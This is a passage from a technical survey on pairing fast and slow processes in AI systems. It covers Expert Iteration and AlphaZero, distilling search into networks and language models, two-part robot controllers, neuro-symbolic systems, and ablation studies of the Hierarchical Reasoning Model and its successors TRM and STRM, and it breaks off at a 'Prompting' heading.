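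By then language models were becoming the main place people looked for System 2. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Bengio noted in *AI can learn to think before it speaks* that o1 scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, against about 13% for GPT-4o. He saw this as a real advance in reasoning but probably only a first step, because o1 still struggled with complicated, long-term planning. Later models have gone well beyond o1. He also expected reasoning models to speed up AI research, which he thought made regulation more urgent.

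Lowe (2024), in *System 2 Reasoning Capabilities Are Nigh*, a paper for a NeurIPS workshop on System 2 reasoning, argued that if existing models could not yet reason as people do, very little was missing. In the five years since Bengio's lecture at the same conference, progress had come mainly from language models that write out their reasoning and have no workspace between competing modules. Like the thoughts in Bengio's 2017 proposal, a chain of thought is sequential and verbal, and each short statement influences what comes next. But a language model can also look back at all of its earlier text, so its thoughts do not pass through a tiny conscious state.

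Bengio's own work moved towards safety. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without having goals of its own. It would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain the answers are. The separation between knowledge of the world and reasoning comes from the earlier programme, but its purpose is now to get useful answers from a system that does not act on the world.

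## Which networks pair a fast component with a slow one, and what do they gain?

Bengio suggested in 2019 that a planner needs a quick process to propose promising plans, and programs for board games already worked this way. A neural network proposes moves in a single forward pass, and a search program then examines where those moves lead. Board games are the best place to measure what each component adds, because researchers can remove one and count how many games the program still wins. Later designs pair a fast network with a large language model, a planner or a logic program, but few of these have been tested as cleanly.

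### Expert Iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, started from dual-process theory. A good player's intuition picks out the moves worth studying, and studying them gradually improves the intuition. Most game-playing networks of the time had only the equivalent of intuition, since they chose moves without looking ahead and were trained without the help of a slower process.

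Anthony and colleagues worked with Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect a pair of opposite edges. Their slow component was Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates thousands of games from the current position, gives more simulations to moves that have done well so far, and finally plays the move it has tried most often. Their method, Expert Iteration, repeats four steps:

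1. The network plays against itself, which produces a varied set of positions.
2. The tree search analyses each position, with 10,000 simulations.
3. The network trains to predict the results of the search.
4. The search starts using the new network to decide which moves to try first, and so becomes a stronger teacher for the next round.

In one version of the third step, the network learned only which move the search chose, and in the other it learned what share of the simulations each move received. Both networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the one that learned the shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. (Elo ratings measure players by their results against each other, and a player 200 points ahead should win about 75% of games.) The shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so the network learns which mistakes matter.

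After more training of this kind, the network won 87 of 162 games against the plain search it had imitated, so one pass through the network played about as well as a search with 10,000 simulations. When Anthony and colleagues then let the network guide the search, the combination beat plain search in 97% of games. Running the network halved the search's speed, so they also tested plain search with twice as many simulations. It won only 56% of games against plain search with the original number, so extra computation explains very little of the gain.

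An identical network trained by reinforcement learning without any search learned more slowly and ended up weaker. The final Hex program, which also had a network for evaluating positions, won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations or iterations per move. It won 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind developed the same method independently and, by the estimate of Anthony and colleagues, trained with about 100,000 times as much computation. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Its network takes a position and returns a probability P for every move and a value v, which estimates who will win. In each simulation the search follows the move a with the highest

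Q(a) + U(a), where U(a) is proportional to P(a) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions reached through the move so far, and N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the network gives one move 60% and another 10%. The first move's bonus starts six times as large, but after five visits it is no larger than the untried move's, and the search will switch unless the first move has led to good positions. The network's initial preference therefore guides the search early on, and the results of the search matter more later.

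After 1,600 simulations, the shares of visits form a new set of move probabilities, π. If three moves received 1,200, 300 and 100 visits, π is 75%, 19% and 6%. These are usually much better than the network's own P, and training moves the network towards them by minimising

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the game's actual result z. The middle term is smallest when P matches π, and the last term penalizes large weights θ. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

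Two papers report how strong chess programs are without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tournament that included AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives figures for a newer program trained with limited computing power.

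| Program | Network alone | With search | Gain | Search per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 | 5 seconds |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 | 400 simulations |
| Limited-compute program (chess) | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 | 100,000 searches |

Only the AlphaZero and Leela rows share a rating scale, but the gain within each row is large. A player rated 566 points lower would expect to score about 4%. But the returns from search diminish. In the limited-compute program, the last tenfold increase added only 137 points.

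The networks also play well without search. AlphaGo Zero's network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which used search to beat the European champion in 2015. The network also lets the search examine far fewer positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, then a champion program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games between them.

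Tree search partly satisfies the definition of deliberate thinking that Evans and Stanovich defend. It works through imagined positions while keeping them separate from the one on the board, which is the decoupling they require. But it doesn't depend on a small working memory, since it stores statistics for thousands of positions at once. It also relies on a perfect simulator, which few real problems offer. The rules of Go specify exactly what follows from each move and who has won.

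### How much of the search can a network learn?

If training keeps moving the network's output closer to the search's, the search might eventually become unnecessary. Ruoss and colleagues tested this with a transformer of 270 million weights. They used Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, and trained the transformer to predict the resulting 15.3 billion evaluations. The transformer has no explicit search, but it scores each legal move separately, and a typical position has about 30. In their tournament it reached an Elo rating of 2,299, against 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the evaluations. It solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. The transformer had learned most of what the search could do, but making it larger did not close the gap.

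Ruoss and colleagues call the transformer's play grandmaster level because it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think this claim goes beyond the evidence, since online ratings are well above in-person ones and nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls. Even so, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of Leela's newer networks, choosing each move in a single pass, won all five games against a human rated above 2100.

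Miłosz and colleagues also give two reasons why training a network to imitate a search prepares it poorly to play without one. The share of the search's visits that each move receives is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that will not look ahead. The training positions come from games played with search, and the network alone is a weaker player that reaches different positions. Other researchers found that on some puzzles the middle layers of such a network compute the winning move, but the last layers replace it with a safer one.

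To correct this, Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network further through self-play without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its playing strength stayed the same or improved only slightly. A version trained only on puzzles gained the most on them but lost about 260 Elo points in actual play. So training a fast network to reproduce difficult deliberate solutions can damage its general judgment. The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela in April 2026.

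### Distillation in language models

A language model can also learn from its own slower procedures. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran several techniques that make a model produce intermediate text, then trained the same model to give the final answers directly. According to a summary on the Chinese site Chaitin, this training doesn't need known correct answers. The model answers each question several times with the slow procedure, and if the answers mostly agree, the question and answer go into a training set. The model then learns to produce the answer without the intermediate text.

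The results depended on the technique. System 2 Attention distilled well. In this technique, described in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023), the model first rewrites its input to remove irrelevant or misleading material, then answers from the rewritten version. Rephrasing a question before answering it also distilled well on some reasoning tasks. Distillation worked for Branch-Solve-Merge too, in which a model judges other models' answers by splitting the judgment into parts and combining the results.

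Yu and colleagues found that several distilled models beat the original quick answers and used less compute than the slow procedures. According to the Chaitin summary, some outperformed the slow procedure they had learned from.

The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models* highlights that chain of thought for complex maths did not distil. This failure makes sense if a hard calculation needs more steps than a single pass can perform. System 2 Attention, by contrast, mostly teaches the model to ignore certain things, which a single pass can do.

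One approach keeps some extra steps but reduces the computation they need. *DART* (2025) trains a model to replace its written reasoning with a few "silent thought" tokens, and pushes their internal states towards those that written reasoning would have produced. Training can also teach a model to reason at length in its quick mode. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B learned from its own thinking mode. With thinking switched off, its average answer on competition maths grew from about 3,700 tokens to roughly 16,000 or more, almost as long as in thinking mode, and many answers contained a stray marker for the end of a chain of thought.

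Yu and colleagues compare distillation to learning a new drive to work, which takes concentration at first and very little after a few weeks. Consistency matters for both human practice and distillation. In Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments, people learned to spot targets automatically when the same characters were always targets, but practice helped much less when characters kept switching between target and distractor. Distillation likewise works best when the slow procedure does much the same thing every time. Similarly, few people can multiply 17 by 24 at a glance, even after working out many other products.

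A driver who takes a wrong turn finds out, but a model trained on its own answers may not, because agreement among those answers shows only that the model is consistent. If its slow procedure kept answering 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem, distillation would teach it to make the same mistake faster. AlphaGo Zero was protected from this because the result of every game corrected its network's estimates. Distilled knowledge can also become outdated, like the habits of the rats in Daw and colleagues' model. If the rules of Hex changed, a search program could apply the new rules at once, while its network would keep suggesting moves for the old game.

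### LeCun's two modes

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design for machines that act in the physical world. Nobody has written down the rules of that world, so the machine has to learn its own simulator. In slides for an April talk, LeCun (2022) divided the machine into six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts future states. A cost module measures how undesirable a state is, an actor finds good sequences of actions, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs. A configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

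VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* traces the two modes in LeCun's design to Kahneman. In Mode-1, perception feeds the actor, which immediately computes an action. In Mode-2, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts what would happen, the cost module scores the outcome, and the actor revises the sequence until the cost is low. For example, someone who needs to drive in a nail and has no hammer would use Mode-2. The configurator would set perception to look for heavy, solid objects, and the cost module would assess whether each one is close enough and easy to hold. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* says all six modules should be differentiable. The machine can then calculate how a small change to an action would change the cost, and improve the plan in small steps instead of trying alternatives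 at random.

LeCun also wanted Mode-2 to train Mode-1, so that the machine could turn a plan it often needs into a reflex. This is Expert Iteration with a learned world model in place of the rules of a game. The proposal contained no experiments. The best-known system to follow from it is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025. It learned to predict video from more than a million hours of footage, and a second version learned the effects of a robot's actions from about 62 hours of recordings. The second version could then control robot arms to pick up and place objects in laboratories where it had not trained. It chose actions by comparing their predicted results with a picture of the goal. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, so a quick policy would have been useful. But V-JEPA 2 had only the planning half of the design, so it did not test whether combining the two modes helps.

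### Robot controllers with two parts

Other robot builders started with a speed problem. A humanoid robot has to adjust its hands many times a second, but a language model large enough to interpret "put the groceries away" takes a tenth of a second or more for each pass. In 2025 the robot maker Figure and the chip maker NVIDIA both solved this by running a large network slowly and a small one quickly, and called them System 2 and System 1. The table is based on the companies' own descriptions of Figure's Helix and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.

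| | Helix | GR00T N1 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow part | Vision-language model, 7 billion weights | Vision-language model, about 1.3 billion weights |
| Its input | Camera images, the robot's position, a command in words | Camera images, a command in words |
| Its speed | 7 to 9 times a second | 10 times a second |
| Fast part | Transformer, 80 million weights | Transformer that refines random noise into movements |
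| Its input | Camera images, the robot's position, the slow part's output | The robot's position, the slow part's output |
| Its speed | 200 commands a second | 120 commands a second |
| Connection | A single vector | A series of vectors, read by attention |

In Helix, the two parts run at the same time on separate processors. The slow part keeps overwriting a vector in shared memory, and the fast part reads the latest version. That vector is always slightly out of date, so Figure trained the parts together with a matching delay. In GR00T N1, the fast part gets visual information only through the slow part's vectors. It generates 16 commands at a time, so it needs far fewer passes to issue 120 commands a second.

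In both systems, "System 2" means a larger network that updates less often. It makes one pass per update, writes no chain of thought, and does not represent imagined situations separately from the real one. Neither part deliberates by Evans and Stanovich's definition, and the slow part is closer to a person's quick recognition of a scene and a request. In January 2026, Figure announced its next version, Helix 02, which added a "System 0" that runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. The number of parts evidently depends on how fast each job must run and has little to do with psychology.

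Neither Figure's announcement nor NVIDIA's original report includes an ablation that tests whether having two parts helps for any reason other than letting the robot act while a large model is still computing. Researchers could run one in a simulator by pausing the simulated world while a single large network computes each movement, then comparing the results with those of the two-part system. If the single network did as well, the split would be a way of coping with slow hardware, and faster chips would make it unnecessary. Better results from the two-part system would suggest that the division of labour itself helps.

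The closest evidence comes from navigation in simulated buildings, where time stops while the agent computes. *Run, Ruminate, and Regulate* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that follows instructions such as "Bring me the towel". A network of 160 million weights, trained on such tasks, chooses each step. When the agent seems lost, the language model GPT-4o takes over for the rest of the journey, describing the surroundings, making a plan and then picking a direction. On the REVERIE benchmark, the agent scored 3.28 points higher than the best earlier system on reaching the target by a short route. It used about a fifth of the computing time of other methods that query a large language model.

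The building does not change while the agent computes its next move, so speed cannot explain the higher score. The gain may come from combining two kinds of training, since the small network learned routes and GPT-4o learned what kitchens and towels are. Comparing the agent with earlier systems cannot separate the effect of training from any benefit of using both fast and slow processing.

### Networks paired with logic or search programs

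Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network with a program that manipulates symbols by explicit rules. Their designers often identify the network with System 1 and the program with System 2. Gronchi and Perini (2024), in *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models*, argue that psychologists' theories could show engineers how to connect the two. Most serial systems, for example, run the network and the program in a fixed order, whereas in people the order of System 1 and System 2 can vary with the problem. Gronchi and Perini found no AI system like the hybrid model that De Neys and Glumicic proposed in 2008, in which a shallow monitor is always active and deeper analysis starts only when needed.

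The argument equates deliberate thinking with the use of rules, which is doubtful because Evans and Stanovich do not define deliberate thinking that way. Gronchi and Perini cite Bengio's 2019 lecture in support, although Bengio used that lecture to oppose pairing networks with rule-based programs. The practical argument for such pairings is stronger. Networks cope well with noisy data and produce plausible ideas quickly, but they make mistakes. A program that applies exact rules makes no invalid steps, but it can have too many possibilities to search.

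Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, built a system of this kind for ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which one has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The system represents each object as a long vector that still has readable parts. A small dog, for example, would be

a = SIZE ⊛ SMALL + SPECIES ⊛ DOG

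where ⊛ is an operation that ties two vectors together. Combining a with the inverse of SIZE gives something close to SMALL, plus noise that the system can remove by looking up the most similar vector it knows. Similarities between vectors act as intuition and suggest which rules to try, and a search tests programs built from those rules.

Joffe and Eliasmith's system solved 94.5% of the problems in Sort-of-ARC, a simplified version of ARC, and 83.1% of those in the one-dimensional 1D-ARC, where it beat GPT-4 with far less computation. On ARC-AGI-1 itself, it solved 10.8% of the training puzzles and 3.0% of the evaluation puzzles. People solve about 85%. They present the results as preliminary. Almost a year earlier, OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by writing long chains of thought, without a separate symbolic program.

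DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, is a more successful pairing. A symbolic program derives everything it can from the facts of a geometry problem. If it gets stuck, a language model suggests a point or line to add to the diagram, and the program tries again. DeepMind compared this to thinking fast and slow. The symbolic program alone solved 14 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved 18 with human-written rules of thumb for adding points and lines, and 25 with the language model. With GPT-4 making the suggestions, it solved only 15, so the gain required a network trained for this job.

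Gronchi and Perini ask whether such designs still need the symbolic part if a network can learn to solve structured problems by itself, as De Neys's theory of logical intuitions suggests people sometimes can. The symbolic part may not be necessary for finding answers, as o3's result on ARC-AGI-1 indicates, but it remains useful for checking them. Every step of an AlphaGeometry proof comes from a program that applies valid rules, so a bad suggestion from the network wastes time but cannot make the proof wrong.

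## Does splitting a network into fast and slow modules improve its reasoning?

Most designers of two-part systems have not tested whether the split itself helps. Other researchers have tested it for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network published in June 2025 by Sapient Intelligence, an AI company in Singapore. HRM has a fast module and a slow module, with 27 million weights in all. It beat much larger language models on several kinds of puzzle after training on only about 1,000 examples of each. The code was public, and over the next year and a half other groups removed or replaced nearly every part of the network.

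### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe two transformer modules of the same size. Each module has a state, which is a grid of numbers with one row for every cell of the puzzle. If x is the puzzle, L is the fast module and H is the slow module, the updates are

fast state ← L(fast state, slow state, x), at every step

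slow state ← H(slow state, fast state), once every T steps

The network reads its answer from the slow state. In the puzzle experiments T is 2 and the cycle runs twice, so the fast module runs four times and the slow module twice. These six runs make up a segment.

An outer loop repeats the segment up to 16 times, each time starting from the previous segment's final states. Each segment makes six module passes, and each module has four layers, so the data can pass through 6 × 4 × 16 = 384 layers, although the network stores the weights of only eight. In training, the network produces a complete answer after every segment. The training program compares this answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights before the next segment begins. The network also learns a halting score, which estimates whether it should stop.

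The state of a recurrent network tends to settle, after which further steps change almost nothing. The two speeds are meant to solve this known problem. In HRM, the fast state can settle while the slow state stays fixed. The slow module then updates, which changes the fast module's input, and the fast state starts settling again towards a different result.

Wang and colleagues base this design on the brain's cortex, which is organised as a hierarchy whose levels work at different speeds and send signals back to one another. They cite theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) and gamma waves (30 to 100) as an example of these speeds, but add that their modules do not correspond to particular rhythms. They mention System 1 and System 2 only when they introduce the halting score, which is meant to let the network spend longer on harder problems. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning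 Models*, found that the released code uses this score in training but almost always runs the maximum number of segments in testing, so the part inspired by dual-process theory hardly affected how long the network worked on a test puzzle.

The modules don't match the two kinds of human thinking very well either. Neither module can answer alone, whereas people often answer by intuition alone. Human deliberation depends on a small working memory, but HRM's slow state is as large as its fast state and uses more of its capacity. On Sudoku, the slow state varied along about 90 effective dimensions and the fast state along about 30. Wang and colleagues compare this with the mouse cortex, where higher areas also use more dimensions than lower ones, but describe the evidence as correlational.

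### Three possible explanations

The table shows the scores Wang and colleagues reported. Sudoku-Extreme consists of very hard Sudokus, and the task in Maze-Hard is to find the shortest path through a 30-by-30 maze. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles. The plain transformer was as large as HRM and answered in a single pass. o3-mini was an OpenAI reasoning model of the time.

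| Test | HRM | Plain transformer | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Maze-Hard | 74.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 21.0% | 34.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

HRM differs from the plain transformer in three ways, any of which could explain its higher scores. It has separate weights for its fast and slow modules, it updates one part of its state less often than the other, and it repeatedly refines its own results, learning from feedback after each round. A network with only one set of weights could still update parts of its state at different rates, and a network with one set of weights and one update rate could still refine its answers.

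### Repeated refinement

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, published its own tests of HRM. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with the 41% that Sapient had claimed on public ones. HRM scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called 32% impressive for such a small network. The nine-point drop is at the high end of normal variation, which arises because the two sets of ARC-AGI-1 tasks may differ in difficulty. ARC Prize would have expected about 10% or less from a network that had simply overfitted the public tasks.

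ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of weights, keeping the rest of the system unchanged. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning. Part of the gap may be because HRM does more arithmetic with the same number of weights.

The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one segment to two, which adds one round of refinement, raised the score by 13 points, and eight segments doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training. A network trained with up to 16 segments but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one. Adding segments during the test helped less. Refinement in training therefore improved the network's first attempt, much as training with a tree search improves a Go network's quick play.

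*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) supports the same conclusion for Sudoku. Rodrigues and Kang trained four other networks of about HRM's size on the same puzzles. Two were transformers that refined a single state 16 times, and they solved 51.4% and 48.4% of the test puzzles, roughly as many as HRM. A plain transformer with one pass solved almost none. These are the best scores from several points in training, and the two single-state networks later fell to 25.4% and 9.6%. A network with one state can therefore match HRM, but it is hard to keep stable.

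### Two modules

Ge and colleagues removed the slow module and enlarged the fast one from four layers to eight. The resulting model performed as well as the original or slightly better, and it trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, went further with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses a single two-layer network, f, for both jobs. It still has two states, which she describes without reference to the brain. The state y is the current answer, and z is the reasoning that leads to the next one. In each cycle the network computes

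z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

The two jobs differ in their inputs, because the network receives the puzzle x only when it updates z. The Sudoku version of TRM has about 5 million weights and solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme, against 55.0% for HRM. TRM also did better than HRM on mazes (85.3%), ARC-AGI-1 (44.6%) and ARC-AGI-2 (7.8%). The table shows the Sudoku-Extreme results when she changed one feature at a time.

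| Version of TRM | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Standard: one network, two states | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for z and y | 82.4% |
| Seven states | 77.6% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |

The training shortcut made the largest difference. Training a recurrent network normally involves tracing the error back through all its steps, which takes a lot of memory. HRM traces it through only the last update of each module. This is justified if the states have already settled, but Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that HRM takes only four steps before those updates, and that its states were still changing even in a much longer run. TRM traces the error through a whole cycle of seven steps. HRM's low score on Sudoku may therefore be due more to how Sapient trained it than to its two modules.

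Using separate networks lowered the score by 5 points and doubled the number of weights. This is evidence against the two-module explanation, at least for small sets of puzzles, where extra weights make it easier to memorise the training examples.

Reducing TRM to one state lowered its score by 15.5 points, though it still solved more puzzles than HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the drop to the network having to store its answer and its reasoning in the same place. But y also changes only once for every six changes in z, so removing y eliminates both the separate storage and the slow timescale, and the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

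### Two timescales

A paper from November 2026 comes closer to answering this question. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, replaced TRM's two states with one state s, whose 512 channels change at different rates. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update is

s ← (1 − a) × s + a × f(s + x)

where each channel has its own fixed rate a, between 1 and 1/49. A channel with a rate of 1 keeps only the network's latest output. A channel with a rate of 1/49 changes slowly, and after ten steps 81% of its old value is still there. For a rate of 1/7 the figure is 21%. The network works with all the channels but reads its answer from the slower half.

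This network, called STRM, has as many weights as TRM and does the same amount of computation. On Sudoku-Extreme it solved 92.1% of the puzzles at its best point in training, against 88.3% for a TRM that Glass and colleagues had tuned carefully. By the end of training the gap was wider (91.2% to 77.3%) because TRM's results on new puzzles got worse late in training. STRM also did better on a collection of six types of pencil puzzle (84.7% to 76.3%) and about as well as TRM on mazes. Glass and colleagues then removed features from STRM and measured the effect on Sudoku at the end of training, averaging two runs.

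| Version of STRM | Training puzzles | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Rates from 1 to 1/49 | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Same rates, answer read from all channels | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| One rate of 1/7 for all channels | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| Every rate 1, so no averaging | 99.3% | 55.0% |

Without averaging, the network learned the training puzzles almost perfectly but failed on nearly half of the new ones. Giving every channel the same moderate rate, and so only one timescale, recovered 27 of the 36 lost points. Varying the rates across channels recovered the other 9. Different timescales help on Sudoku, but most of the improvement comes from making the state change gradually, which seems to prevent the network from memorising.

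The benefit probably depends on the task. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compares designs like HRM and TRM in six domains under the same training and testing conditions, changing one choice at a time. It finds that an explicit hierarchy brings "domain-dependent benefits". Glass and colleagues describe the same study as finding that the hierarchy is unnecessary and that unstable states are the main obstacle.

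### Do the modules plan and execute?

Wang and colleagues describe the slow module as a planner and the fast module as working out the details. Rodrigues and Kang tested this by interfering with the states of Sapient's trained networks. On Sudoku, setting the slow state to zero in the last of the 16 segments reduced the share of correct cells by 26 percentage points. Doing the same to the fast state in any one segment lowered it by less than one point. When they replaced the slow state with one from a different Sudoku, the answer shifted towards that puzzle. The slow state thus holds a draft of the solution, as Jolicoeur-Martineau had proposed, rather than an abstract plan.

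In mazes, by contrast, replacing the fast state with one from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth segment onwards. Replacing the slow state had little effect until the last segment. The fast state seems to hold the route while the network works on it, and the slow state matters mainly for the final answer. The modules have different positions in the network, but what each one does depends on the task.

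Researchers who study how HRM solves puzzles have mostly stopped treating the split as important. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites the earlier ablations and treats each segment as a single unit. It adds that once HRM has found a plausible solution, further segments are essentially redundant. Rodrigues and Kang summarize its conclusion as HRM being a structured guesser.

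### Language models with two speeds

Results from language modelling are more favourable to the split. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-weight language model that runs its fast module three times before each of two slow updates. They compared it with networks trained with about the same amount of computation. On DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, HRM-Text scored 82.2%, a transformer that looped at one speed scored 76.2%, and an ordinary transformer with three billion weights scored 77.0%.

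They also trained a version of HRM-Text that used the same weights for both jobs, like TRM. With 0.6 billion weights in each model, the two designs scored almost the same on school maths problems (78.4% for separate modules and 78.5% for shared weights). The shared version needed twice the computation, because each step runs all its weights, while each step with separate modules runs only half. At a billion weights, the shared version was unstable. Separate modules therefore seem to work better here, the opposite of the result on Sudoku. A likely reason is the amount of data, since extra weights encourage memorisation when there are 1,000 puzzles, but HRM-Text had 40 billion tokens to learn from.

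In these experiments, run by several members of Sapient, changes to training and attention helped more than the architecture did. On the school maths problems, an ordinary transformer's score rose from 48.4% to 75.1% when they trained it only to produce answers and let it attend to the whole question at once. Splitting the network into fast and slow modules then raised the score to 84.5%.

The largest gap in favour of two speeds comes from *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026), which compares language models with about 1.2 billion weights trained on web text. The two-speed model's error in predicting the next token was 4.18 nats, while a transformer that repeated the same block at one speed stayed at about 7.6 nats in five separate runs. An error of 4.18 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 65 equally likely tokens, and 7.6 nats to choosing among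 about 2,000.

The models in this comparison differ in more than the number of speeds. Han's two-speed model also has gates, learned controls on how much of the old state to keep, and its fast module receives the encoded input again at every step. Glass and colleagues found that averaging old and new states rescued a one-speed network on Sudoku, so the gates alone might account for much of the gap. The one-speed looped model in the HRM-Text experiments also trained without any such failure. Han's two-speed model was 0.20 nats worse than an ordinary four-layer transformer when both used the same training settings. It was 0.23 nats better after separate tuning, but that result comes from a single run of each configuration.

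In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) describe an English and Danish model with 1.78 billion weights. They built it on the HRM-Text design, which they call reminiscent of Kahneman's ideas. After training, they changed how often each module ran but kept the weights the same. The table shows how this affected the model's results on school maths problems.

| Slow runs | Fast runs before each slow run | Total runs | Problems solved |
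|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 46.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 81.1% |
| 2 | 3 (as trained) | 8 | 86.7% |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 84.4% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 0.5% |

The two modules clearly do different jobs, since with 12 module runs the model can solve 84.4% of the problems or almost none, depending on how many of those runs are slow. However, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues note that their model may simply have adapted to two slow updates, and that other numbers might work with different training. Modules also often failed to specialise in the artificial tasks that Mittal and colleagues designed. Extra computation does not help Mimir, whereas STRM's score on Sudoku rose from 91.2% to 96.7% when it ran 64 segments instead of 16.

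Mimir's overall scores don't show whether two speeds are better than one. It averaged 77.8% on a set of English tests, against 60.7% for Ouro 1.4B, a looped model with one speed, but the two learned from very different data. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues did not train a one-speed model on Mimir's data.

### Small puzzles and memorised tasks

Most of the evidence comes from networks that each learned one kind of puzzle, and their ARC-AGI scores are easy to misread. A person answering an ARC-AGI task sees its worked examples, but HRM gets only the new grid and an identification number for the task. It learned which transformation goes with that number during training, on data that included the worked examples of the evaluation tasks but not the test answers. HRM therefore can't attempt a new task without further training.

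ARC Prize trained HRM on the 400 evaluation tasks alone, leaving out 560 other tasks that Sapient had used. It scored 31%, compared with 41% when trained on the full set. Most of its performance thus came from learning the specific test tasks rather than from skills that carried over from other tasks. Like HRM, TRM identifies tasks by number.

The way training data is prepared can matter as much as the architecture. To get more training mazes, TRM's code rotated and reflected each maze together with its solution. But a maze can have several equally short paths, and the rotated solution was often not the one the test counted as correct. After Glass and colleagues fixed this, TRM's best score on mazes rose to 94.5%, from the 85.3% that Jolicoeur-Martineau had published. That gain is larger than the gap between TRM and STRM on Sudoku, pencil puzzles or mazes when each network is measured at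 its best point in training. TRM's best network for Sudoku, which has no attention layers, solved none of the mazes.

Comparisons between the published models are also hard to interpret. The Universal Reasoning Model, which loops a single transformer at one speed, scored 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1, well above HRM and TRM, but according to Glass and colleagues it had twice as many blocks as TRM and trained for twice as many rounds. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) notes that the three models differ in size, training, halting and data preparation, so their scores do not isolate the effect of how they organise their repeated steps.

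## Did deliberate reasoning in language models need a new architecture?

Networks like HRM learn one kind of puzzle at a time, whereas language models can reason about almost any subject. Their developers achieved this without the components that Bengio's programme recommended. Goyal and Bengio had written that deep learning needed to be extended "in qualitative and not just quantitative ways", and they and their colleagues built mostly structural extensions, such as competing modules and a shared workspace. From 2022 onwards, ordinary transformers began to solve multi-step problems once people prompted them, and later trained them, to write out their reasoning.

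### Prompting

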